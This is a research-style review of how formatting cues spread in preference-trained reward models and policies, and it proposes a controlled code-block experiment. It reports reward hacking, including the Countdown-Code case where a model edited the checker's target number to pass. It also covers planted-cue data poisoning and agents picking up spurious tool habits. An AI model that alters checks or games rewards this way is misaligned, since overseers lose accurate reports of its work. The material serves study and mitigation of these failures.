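In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a phrase rather than markup, adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of the preferred answer in 10% of about 700,000 preference pairs. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from Gemma-2-9B and added the phrase to a random 5% to 50% of the answers. The reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than a reward model trained to ignore such artifacts did.

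Best-of-n selection can make even a rare phrase common. Suppose 5% of answers contain the phrase. A reward model that ignores the phrase would pick an answer containing it 5% of the time. A reward model that always ranks answers with the phrase first would pick such an answer 34% of the time from 8 candidates and 96% of the time from 64, because a larger set is more likely to include at least one.

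These experiments planted a cue in the reward model's data. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) planted one in the preference pairs for DPO itself. They ended every answer in UltraFeedback with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators, biased toward some names, then voted on the pairs. The favored race-coded names won only about 67% of the time in pairs that differed only in the name. Before DPO, the policy signed with names from each group about half the time. Afterward, it gave the favored race-coded names a probability of 99% and the favored gender-coded names 96% to 97%. Models with half a billion and 8 billion parameters behaved almost identically.

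### Real annotators who like markdown

Ferrara and colleagues also tested a cue that nobody had planted. MultiPref is a public dataset of judgments by 227 human annotators. When one answer contained markdown and the other didn't, the one with markdown won about 73% of the time. This is a stronger preference than the simulated annotators' votes showed for the race-coded names, yet DPO hardly changed how often the policies used markdown:

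| Model | Markdown rate before DPO | After DPO | Average length before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.3% | 61.8% ± 5.3 | 289 tokens | 385 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 56.7% ± 3.4 | 310 tokens | 378 tokens |

The increase in markdown is within the variation between training runs, while the increase in length is far outside it. Annotators had preferred longer answers about as often as answers with markdown, so the strength of their preference can't explain the difference.

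Ferrara and colleagues used the DPO-trained policy's probabilities to predict the annotators' choices on new pairs. The predictions were 6.6 percentage points more accurate for pairs in which only one answer had markdown than for the other pairs. So a policy can learn to favor markdown when it scores answers without using it much more when it writes them.

Several things could explain why the signature spread and the markdown didn't. A signature is a single choice at the end of an answer, unrelated to the rest. Markdown tends to come with longer answers and particular kinds of content, so DPO may have reinforced those instead. The researchers adjusted the markdown rate for length, which leaves out any markdown that came only with longer answers. They had also fine-tuned the starting model on the answers that most annotators chose, so it may have already learned their preference for markdown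 before DPO began.

The earlier planting experiments show what a model can learn from a clean signal, but a natural preference of the same strength may have a much smaller effect on what the policy writes, at least with offline DPO. Online training may be different, as the earlier policy with 41.5% bold text suggests. Even the 2026 experiments used models from 2024, and no published result of this kind covers a current frontier model.

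### When the cue leaves accuracy unchanged

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, measured how well models did three tasks after training on flawed data. The tasks were school mathematics, answering questions about a document, and writing under constraints. They built nine kinds of flawed dataset, each in two versions, with the flaw in either 10% or 90% of the data. In six kinds, a pattern correlated with the preferred answers. The other three restricted the range of answers, for example to results between 1 and 5.

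The researchers trained 162 models, starting from Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and using three methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate the preferred answers; DPO; and KTO, which is related to DPO but uses single answers labeled good or bad instead of comparing pairs. The table shows accuracy with the flaw in 10% and then 90% of the data, averaged over the three sizes.

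| Flaw in the training data | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: preferred answers contain a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7% | 77.5 → 78.1% | 80.2 → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: correct results are all between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3% | 78.7 → 77.9% | 80.0 → 75.1% |
| Documents: preferred answers contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9% | 30.5 → 30.7% | 31.1 → 30.6% |
| Documents: preferred answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3% | 31.1 → 30.2% | 30.4 → 31.7% |
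| Documents: answers come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0% | 30.5 → 30.1% | 30.2 → 29.0% |
| Documents: the preferred answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8% | 30.9 → 28.4% | 30.7 → 20.0% |
| Constraints: preferred answers use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9% | 40.1 → 37.1% | 38.4 → 39.9% |

The two remaining datasets also used the writing task. Accuracy on them never rose above 14% and was often zero, so it could not fall much.

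Shuieh and colleagues conclude that more spurious data often, but not always, made models worse. Of the 27 accuracy averages, 12 fell, 13 rose and two stayed the same. The large drops came from flaws that changed which answers the model saw, such as always preferring "no answer". The planted words and dates, the flaws most like a format cue, changed no average by more than 2.4 percentage points, and most of the changes were increases.

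They also conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in mathematics, while SFT is stronger on document questions. Average accuracy supports this ranking, except that SFT did worst when "no answer" was the preferred answer in 90% of the data. However, the gaps between methods were already there at 10%, so they don't show which method resists a cue better. SFT also trained for three epochs at a learning rate about seven times DPO's, while DPO and KTO trained for one epoch, so SFT probably changed the original model more.

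Some of the planted features were also weak cues or useful content. In mathematics, the planted words were "the", "number" and "in", which appear in most solutions anyway. In the published example for dates, the question is when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut, so the preferred answer has to include a date.

Zhang and colleagues found a strong effect from less than 1% of the data, but they measured how often a scorer preferred the cue and how often a policy wrote it. Shuieh and colleagues measured whether the final answer was right, so both findings can hold. A model can start putting every answer in a code block and still get the same number right. The policies trained by iterative DPO did something close to this. Their use of bold text rose from 0.37% to 26.9%, while their score on GSM8K rose by 3.6 points and their score on HumanEval fell by 0.6.

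Accuracy falls when the cue replaces something the task needs, or when a model learns the cue instead of the task. A model that could already solve school mathematics before post-training is less at risk of this than one learning the task from the flawed data. An accuracy test can therefore miss a formatting shortcut completely.

### Cues that nobody meant to plant

A cue can also appear by accident, and in far more pairs than in these experiments. *RM-R1* (2025) reports such a cue in Skywork's public set of 80,000 preference pairs. In about 30% of the data, mostly mathematics and code, rejected answers consistently contain a marker that chat software uses to open a speaker's turn, and preferred answers don't. A reward model can get all those pairs right without checking any mathematics or code, so it may learn less about correctness. A policy gains little from this cue because it rarely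 writes such markers.

The choice of which models write the answers can have a similar effect. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that spurious features are more likely when the preference data come from only a few pairs of models than when they come from a large, diverse pool. In the extreme case, one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, so if only the first puts its results in code blocks, the code block predicts every label.

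### No direct test of code blocks

No published experiment seems to have tested training data with a code block in every preferred answer and in none of the rejected ones. The closest cues tested are bold text and lists. The same number of planted pairs affected those two differently, so the results don't give a reliable estimate for code blocks.

A cue in every preference pair would be about 70 times as common as the most frequent cue that Zhang and colleagues tested, so a reward model would very probably learn to favor code blocks. The policy's behavior is harder to predict. In online training, the policy can receive the bonus for code blocks only if it sometimes writes one, which may be rare in answers to calendar questions. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't have this limit, because the preferred answers already contain code blocks.

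Two reinforcement learning experiments involve code but test something else. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted tags in the prompts, not in the answers. A tag associated with web search increased needless searches on mathematics problems by up to 39.2%, while a tag associated with code had only a modest effect on needless Python calls on factual questions. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model for putting a result in a box, even if the result was wrong. After training, the model reasoned in Python more often, although the reward did not depend on using code.

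## Why can code become the dominant format when only correctness is rewarded?

A format can spread without a bonus if answers in that format are correct more often. Suppose a policy writes half its answers to word problems as code and half as prose, and 60% of the code answers and 30% of the prose answers are correct. The reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, so code answers receive 0.3 more on average. If the policy can change only how often it uses each format, this difference works like a format bonus of 0.3. The share of code would then rise from 50% to about 95%, according to the odds formula for a constant bonus with $\beta=0.1$.

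A policy that could distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones would keep the correct ones in both formats and drop the rest, and code would make up only two-thirds of what remained. But learning which prose answers are wrong is much harder than learning to start more answers with a line of code. The share of answers in code can therefore change long before accuracy within either format does.

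### Two styles of code and one of prose

Most open models come with little information about their pretraining data, so researchers can't tell how often a model saw a format before reinforcement learning. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Nearly all their data mixes had general mathematical text plus some of these sets of solved problems:

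- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, each solved by a Python function that always has the same name and repeats the question in a comment at the top.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, solved by code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, solved in prose.

The function name and the tags let the researchers count how often a model used each style. They then trained the models on school mathematics questions, mostly with PPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. They ran answers written as code to get the result, so a model that set up the right calculation didn't have to carry it out.

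One training mix had four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, the 150-million-parameter model trained on it wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. Within the first pass through the questions, it switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM style. Both styles are code, but in other mixes the small models also gave up prose for TinyGSM. The switch usually coincided with the largest gain in accuracy, and the models usually settled on the style that had been most accurate before reinforcement learning.

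When the mix had eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four, the model again gave more accurate answers in the TinyGSM style and started with similar shares of the two styles, but this time the OpenMathInstruct1 style became dominant. The trained model was less accurate than the one from the four-copy mix, and its accuracy fell toward the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning.

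They don't explain why the less accurate style won. Accuracy before training determines only the first updates, so a style that improves faster could overtake one that started out more accurate. Its early lead can become permanent because the policy then rarely samples the other style.

When the mix had all three styles, the larger, 1-billion-parameter model switched to prose, although prose was its least common style at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. It also settled on prose when the only other style was TinyGSM. When the mix had TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 but no prose dataset, it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at solving problems in prose, while small ones depend on the simpler code. So a preference for code in one model doesn't show that reinforcement learning favors code in general.

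A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety in format under PPO but not under GRPO. With PPO, raising the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 kept some prose in the small model's answers, though TinyGSM still dominated. Accuracy on a single attempt was about the same as with the weaker penalty. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts held steady, whereas it had fallen slightly with the weaker penalty. With GRPO, the model still switched entirely to TinyGSM at the higher coefficient. Zhao and colleagues think the algorithms differed because their GRPO code put the penalty in the loss, while their PPO code subtracted it from the reward.

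A habit can spread during reinforcement learning even if it can't affect the result. For example, a model pretrained only on TinyGSM used two kinds of quotation marks around the comment in its functions, but settled on one kind during reinforcement learning, although Python gives the same result with either. This is probably because GRPO gives every token in a correct answer the same advantage, including the quotation marks. If one kind happens to appear more often in correct answers, the policy learns to use it along with whatever made the answers correct.

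### When code helps and when it hurts

Shao and colleagues studied the use of code in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote Python in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It had no way to run the code, so it wrote the program and then predicted the output.

These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. (A table in the same preprint gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the model's overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Code also went with higher accuracy in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT were less accurate when they used it:

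| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

If accuracy drives the choice of format, a correctness reward should reduce the use of code in the last two models, and it did. Averaged over the rewards that changed its choice of format, 93.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's improvement came from questions where it switched from code to prose. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions where it switched from prose to code.

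The accuracies in the table could be misleading if a model uses code mainly for easy questions. Shao and colleagues therefore made the models start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the gain may not be due to code, because even meaningless filler text in the prompt could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy. But rewarding answers that contained the word "python" helped at least as much as the prompt, and it raised the share of answers with code above 99% within 20 training steps.

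A correctness reward can make code dominant temporarily. When trained with this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code much more often at first, then less often as its prose answers improved. By step 150, it used code for 237 of the 500 questions, fewer than the 325 before training, and its accuracy was 78.2%.

Code also stayed dominant under other rewards. Shao and colleagues tried rewarding any answer with a boxed result, rewarding answers that matched a wrong label, and giving rewards at random. The first two raised the share of code to about 90% within 15 steps. Random rewards took longer but eventually raised it to 95.6%. After 300 steps, accuracy had risen by 13.8 points with the reward for boxed results, 24.1 with wrong labels and 21.4 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct labels.

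Code explains part of these gains. When the researchers rewarded answers that contained a box but not the word "python", accuracy no longer improved. Rewarding answers that matched wrong labels still improved accuracy on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code wasn't the only useful habit that training could bring out. Most Llama and OLMo models gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse.

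### Why random rewards might favor code

The increase in code under random rewards is puzzling because an answer is equally likely to earn 0 or 1 whether or not it is correct or uses code, so its expected advantage in GRPO is zero.

Shao and colleagues attribute the increase to clipping, a rule that limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. Once an update has raised a token's probability by 20%, GRPO stops raising it further. A token with a probability of 0.01 can quickly reach its limit of 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never applies. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and a model that usually writes code could come to write even more of it.

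When the researchers turned clipping off or arranged the batches so that clipping never applied, the share of code didn't rise in the same way over 650 steps. But unclipped runs varied widely with the random seed, and some reached high accuracy by chance. The 2025 preprint left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the ICML 2026 version by Shao and colleagues gives clipping bias as the explanation.

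Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They repeated the random-reward experiment several times with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages to zero, while even a small bias adds up if it stays in the same direction.

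Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training questions. Without clipping, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training broke down around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains.

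Their theory doesn't fully explain these results. In a group of $G$ answers with $c$ correct, accurate rewards would put the correct answers above the group mean by a total of $c(G-c)/G$. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards reduce this total by the same amount on average, which leaves zero. The variation around this average is smaller when nearly all answers are correct, so strong models should train more steadily, but this doesn't explain why they improve.

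Chen and colleagues also focus on accuracy and how varied the outputs are, not on how often the model uses code. Clipping could therefore still be why code spread in the original experiment, even if accuracy can rise without clipping.

Memorized test questions are another possible explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and the review treats the question as open. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the prompt also mattered. Training with random rewards on strings of random tokens gave very different results depending on whether the strings came with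 a mathematics instruction.

This dispute matters less for accurate rewards, because a difference in success rates is then enough to make a format spread.

### What a reward for format alone can teach

Formatting can also raise accuracy by letting a program find the result. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models with a reward of 1 for a properly formatted mathematical answer, correct or not, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a reward for matching the known answer.

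The two rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost equally for about the first 15 steps, which accounted for roughly 85% of the total improvement. The model trained only on format barely improved from then on, even after 100 steps. GRPO makes such a plateau likely, because a format reward has no effect once every answer in a group has the right format.

The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests before training and with each reward.

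| Starting model | Before | Correctness reward | Format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra mathematics training | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% |

The format reward produced 91% of the correctness reward's gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only 59% for the Llama model and 44% for Mathstral. Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly activates knowledge that a model already has. The results for the Qwen models fit this well, but for Llama and Mathstral, a large part of the gain came only when the reward depended on whether the answer was correct.

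DeepSeek-Math may have scored only 0.3% before training because the grading program could hardly read its answers. If so, both rewards fixed the same problem, and the model learned something useful, but it improved its presentation rather than its mathematics.

In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, a format reward worked less well over time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 71.4% accurate at step 150, but the gain reported after 300 steps implies an accuracy of only about 63%. Their reward required only a non-empty box, whereas Xin and colleagues also used software to check that the content was valid mathematics. The training setups differed in other ways too, so the stricter check may not explain the difference in results.

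### When the grading program reads only the code block

When a grading program runs only the text between the code fences, the correctness reward alone favors code blocks. Designers often add a small bonus for a properly fenced block anyway, because a policy that can't yet solve the tasks would otherwise get no reward for using the required format.

Suppose a passing solution earns 1 and a fenced block earns 0.1, and let $s$ be the probability that fenced code passes the tests. A fenced answer earns $s+0.1$ on average and an unfenced one earns 0. The bonus makes up 91% of the fenced answer's average reward when $s$ is 0.01 and 17% when $s$ is 0.5, so it matters most at the start of training and on tasks that the policy can't solve. If every attempt in a group fails and only some are fenced, GRPO's normalization makes a bonus of 0.1 count as much as a bonus of 1.

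A bonus for including a code block does little harm on coding tasks, because the answer has to include one anyway. The bonus becomes a shortcut when the policy can get it by putting a line of nonsense in a code block, or when a designer also gives it on prompts that don't call for code.

### How a useless habit survives a correctness reward

A correctness reward should in principle teach a policy to use code only where it helps. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used arithmetic puzzles with relabeled numbers to test whether a policy can learn this kind of distinction. Working forward suits one type of puzzle, in which the model had to apply a series of operations to a given number. Working backward suits the other, in which the model had the final result and had to find the starting number.

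The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked examples that used one of the two methods at random. The model then solved only about 80% of new puzzles, partly because it chose the wrong method half the time. After GRPO that rewarded only correct results, it chose the right method for each type of puzzle and solved at least 95% of longer puzzles. Models that had seen only one method improved on the puzzles it suited but not on the others. Their accuracy on the longer puzzles leveled off at about 50% or 60%.

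When 90% of the training puzzles suited the forward method, about 90% of the answers used it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute the increase to the model choosing the right method for each puzzle, although the total alone could look like a bias toward working forward. Code use could rise for the same reason. If code rises from 30% to 80% of answers in a training set full of calculations, an engineer needs to measure its use separately for calculations and other prompts to tell whether the policy has learned where code helps or has started using it everywhere.

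The choice of method was easy to learn because the wrong one often led to a wrong answer. But if a policy knows the answer to the question about February, it earns 1 with or without a code block, so the reward doesn't discourage code blocks that the policy has learned to use elsewhere. If training on programming questions spreads code blocks to calendar answers, training on calendar questions won't correct this.

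*Spurious Tool Use* shows how this can happen with web searches. The researchers trained an agent on 500 factual questions, where search was useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter was useful. In one run, all the factual questions had a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. The agent received a reward for a correct final answer and no penalty for searching.

The researchers then put the tag on school mathematics problems, where search was unnecessary. The agent's search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it, while its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. Scoring only the final answers would have shown a 1.4-point difference and missed most of the change in behavior. Unnecessary habits aren't always this harmless, since they take time and can distract a model.

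The agent formed this habit with search but hardly at all with Python. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, but it improved little on the mathematics problems. *Spurious Tool Use* suggests that an agent starts using a tool for the wrong reason only after it has learned to use the tool well. If this also applies to formatting, a policy that is getting better at programming may be more likely to put code blocks in other answers. But the experiment covered only two tools. Tags that suggested code also had little effect on the factual questions, even though the agent had learned to answer them, so the meaning of a tag matters too.

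To remove the habit, the researchers used GPT-5 Nano to classify each tool call as necessary or unnecessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. The search rate on the tagged school problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy on them was 92.8%.

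## How should a controlled experiment be built, and what would each result show?

The planted-cue experiments didn't test code blocks, and some of their comparisons changed several things at once. The proposed experiment would use training sets that are identical except for their code blocks, so differences between the resulting models would come from the code blocks or from chance.

### Training sets that differ only in their code blocks

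Researchers start with 20,000 preference pairs on questions with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, dates and simple facts, so they know which answer in each pair is better. They remove all markup, then label the better answer "preferred" in 80% of the pairs and the worse one in the other 20%. They include wrong labels because the linearized theory of DPO predicts no weight on format if the labels are accurate and some pairs lack the formatting cue. Repeating the training on one of the sets with correct labels would test that prediction.

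The researchers then add code blocks in these proportions:

| Training set | Preferred answers with a code block | Rejected answers with a code block |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% |
| Doses | 1%, 10%, 50% or 90% | 0% |
| Complete | 100% | 0% |
| Reversed | 0% | 100% |

The plain set shows whether the reward model favors code blocks without having seen any in its training pairs. In the balanced set, a coin toss decides whether each answer gets a code block, so the pairs contain evidence that code blocks don't matter. The 1% dose is 200 pairs, and earlier reward models had already started to favor lists at that number.

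To add a code block, the researchers put markdown fences around the first sentence of an answer without changing its words. The answer about February would still say that the month had 28 days, but in a code block. A real program would add content as well as formatting, and one that tests for leap years might make the answer more convincing or useful.

Because the fences make an answer a few tokens longer, the researchers select pairs so that preferred and rejected answers have the same average length once the fences are in place. They also make a second version of every set except the plain one, replacing the code block with a marker. This marker is a fixed string of random characters above and below the first sentence, with as many tokens as the fences. Pretraining gives a base model no basis for associating this string with good answers. If code blocks have a larger effect than the marker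 at the same dose, pretraining probably made them more attractive or easier to learn.

The reversed set helps to separate these two explanations. Let $m_+$ be the average amount that a code block adds to the score after training on the complete set, and $m_-$ the same average after training on the reversed set. If training shifts the score equally far in both directions,

$$\text{taught}=\frac{m_+-m_-}{2},\qquad \text{inherited}=\frac{m_++m_-}{2}$$

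For example, if $m_+=1.6$ and $m_-=-1.0$, the reward model learned a bonus of 1.3 from the data and inherited 0.3 from its base model. The inherited part should be close to zero for the meaningless marker. If the learned part is also larger for code blocks than for the marker, code blocks were easier to learn.

All the reward models should see the same pairs in the same order. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes an experiment on headings, bold text and lists in which the reward models share a base model, a random seed, a learning rate and 5,997 training pairs, and differ only in the labels. To make a feature worth $\delta$ more points, the researchers change the target probability for the relevant pairs from $\sigma(\Delta)$ to $\sigma(\Delta+\delta)$. They then measure how many points each feature actually adds and use that number in their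 analysis instead of the intended one. The code-block experiment should also use the measured bonus, because a tenfold dose may not produce a tenfold bonus.

### What the other pairs contain

"A dose of 10%" is ambiguous until the researchers specify what the other 90% of the pairs contain. In the sets above, those pairs have no code blocks, so an answer with a code block never loses to one without. According to the exact theory, the format weight then grows as long as training continues, even at a dose of 1%.

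The result is different if the other pairs are balanced. With a dose $d$, only the preferred answer has a code block in $d+(1-d)/4$ of the pairs, and only the rejected answer has one in $(1-d)/4$. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier worked example, the format weight settles at

$$b=\ln\frac{1+3d}{1-d}$$

The formatting weight is 0.04 at a dose of 1%, 0.37 at 10%, 1.6 at 50% and 3.6 at 90%. With 20% label errors, the content weight is 1.39, so formatting would outweigh content only at doses above about 43%. Running the 10% dose with and without counterexamples would show whether a small dose is enough only when the data contain none.

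### From reward models to policies

The researchers train a policy against each reward model. They first fine-tune the starting policy on examples in which 10% of answers have a code block and another 10% have the meaningless marker. An ordinary policy never writes the marker, so without this step reinforcement learning could never spread it, even if the reward model gave it as much reward as a code block.

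This also allows a numerical prediction. If the reward model adds 0.3 for a code block and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the odds formula predicts that the format rate will rise from 10% to about 69%. The training algorithm shouldn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, since this can remove the effect of the bonus's size.

Each result should be compared with the result for a policy whose reward model was trained on the plain set. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) applies the same correction in tests that plant text in a passage to see whether a model will cite it. Because the model would have made some of those citations anyway, the researchers subtract the citation rate measured in a control without the planted text. Likewise, if code blocks appear in 60% of answers after training with the complete set and 45% after training with the plain set, the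 planted cue accounts for only 15 of the 60 percentage points.

### Five measurements

The researchers test the trained models on prompts that did not appear in training. Two of the tests concern the reward model and three the policy:

- **Matched pairs** show how often the code block wins and how many points it adds.
- **Conflict pairs** show whether a code block can outweigh better content. The reward model also scores the same pairs without the code block, to show how often it recognizes the better answer when formatting gives no hint.
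- **Prompts where code is unsuitable**, such as requests for a letter of condolence, show how far the habit has spread.
- **Explicit requests for plain text** show whether the policy can suppress the habit when a user asks.
- **Accuracy without markup** shows whether the answers themselves have changed. A program removes the fences and markers from every answer before checking the result, so that formatting can't affect the grade.

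Researchers should fix these tests and the comparisons between them before they see any results. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows why the details of the plan matter. It tested whether a preference model would favor the outputs of post-trained models, which contain more citations. To control for the number of citations, its plan allowed comparisons of texts whose counts differed by at most one. But base models averaged 0.09 citations per text and the final models 1.31, so a text with none could still be compared with a text with one, which was the main difference in the data. The researchers later added an exact match and reported it as a change to the plan. A tolerance of one would be equally useless for code blocks, because the cue is the difference between none and one.

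### Why the reward and the accuracy need separate records

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the training reward can be by itself. Its models must combine a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The puzzle is in one Python file and the program that checks the solution is in another, and the model can edit both. The proxy reward, used in training, is 1 if the checking program, with any edits the model has made, accepts the solution. The true reward, which the researchers record but don't use in training, is 1 if the solution solves the original puzzle.

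In one puzzle, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. A model couldn't find a solution, so it changed the target to 175, which equals 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. This earned a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, the combination that Khalifa and colleagues define as reward hacking.

Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to do this. The researchers then fine-tuned the remaining models on 15,599 solutions by o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions with a proxy reward of 1, but about 1.2% of these were hacks. After this preparation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most likely token. Its true reward fell while its proxy reward rose, so training would have looked successful to anyone who recorded only the proxy. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated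 the training, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Larger doses led to earlier hacking in all three models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the hacking rate eventually reached about 80% at every dose, while in the two Qwen models it stayed lowest at the 5% dose. They attribute these differences to the proportion of hacks. But in a set of fixed size, a larger proportion also means a larger number, so this test alone doesn't show which matters.

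Their main experiment gives some evidence that the proportion matters. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate was below 20% with about 187 hacks among 15,599 training examples, and about 80% with 100 hacks among 2,000. But the larger set also contained many more honest solutions. The code-block experiment could separate the two by using 200 cue pairs in sets of 2,000 and 20,000.

For formatting, the proxy is the reward model's score and the true reward is accuracy without markup. The researchers also need to record the format rate, because a correct answer in a needless code block earns both rewards. Such an answer wouldn't count as a hack in *Countdown-Code*, but it could still result from a shortcut.

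### How many test pairs and training runs are enough?

Even for a reward model with no preference, chance moves the measured win rate away from 50%. With 200 matched pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}\approx0.035$$

or about 3.5 percentage points. The baseline reward model of Zhang and colleagues chose bold text in 57.5% of 200 pairs. This is 2.1 standard errors above 50%, and an unbiased scorer would be at least this far from 50% in about 4% of tests. That is weak evidence of bias, especially in a study with many tests. With ten independent tests of unbiased scorers, the chance of at least one such result is about a third.

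The same reward model chose lists in 51% of pairs, which is 0.3 standard errors above 50% and so is no evidence of bias. This result doesn't prove the model is neutral either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 58%. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error would be 1.1 points, so a result of 57.5% would be strong evidence of bias, and a result of 51% would rule out all but a small bias.

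Scoring more test pairs can't correct for differences between training runs. If five reward models trained on the same set with different seeds have win rates with a standard deviation of 6 points, their average has a standard error of 2.7 points, no matter how many pairs each model scores.

Such differences can be large. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained models in programming environments where cheating was possible, then tested them for other bad behavior. Two runs of Olmo-7B that differed only in the random seed scored 65% and 39% on one of the tests. The researchers also trained control models in the same environments with the cheats disabled. Olmo-7B's control also drifted slightly toward misalignment, so a comparison with the untrained model would have exaggerated the effect of cheating. A 32-billion-parameter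 Olmo model in the same study learned to cheat and later stopped, so the format rate should be measured throughout training, not only at the end.

The code-block experiment has 15 training sets, including those with the marker. Training on each set with every combination of five seeds, two base models and three KL strengths would require 450 policies. The longest experiments by Khalifa and colleagues took up to 60 hours on two GPUs, and 450 runs of that length would take about three years on the same hardware. A smaller plan is to train on all 15 sets with one base model and one KL strength, then vary those two settings, one at a time, for only the plain, balanced, 10% and complete sets. This would require 135 policies.

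### How to read the results

Two reward models could both choose the answer with the code block in 95% of matched pairs but differ on conflict pairs, where only the worse answer has a code block. Suppose each model chooses the better answer 85% of the time when both answers are plain. If one model still chooses the better answer 80% of the time on conflict pairs, formatting mostly breaks ties for that model. If the other model's rate falls to 40%, formatting often overrides content.

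| Result | What it would show | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Code blocks win matched pairs, but better plain answers still win conflict pairs | The cue only breaks ties | Whether the policy still adds code blocks everywhere, since a small bonus can be enough |
| Worse answers with code blocks win conflict pairs | The cue overrides content | How large a content error the code block can outweigh |
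| The format rate rises and accuracy stays the same | Training changed the style of the answers but not their correctness | Whether readers find the answers less useful, and whether the policy obeys requests for plain text |
| Accuracy falls | The cue may have displaced something the task needs | Whether accuracy also falls with the plain and balanced sets, which would point to a general problem with training |

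The last two rows concern the policy, and either could occur with either of the reward models in the first two rows. For example, a reward model that lets formatting override content might do little harm if the policy can already answer the questions correctly.

The complete set is the least informative because its labels fit the code-block rule better than the content rule. If a reward model learned the code-block rule from this set, that would mainly confirm that training worked.

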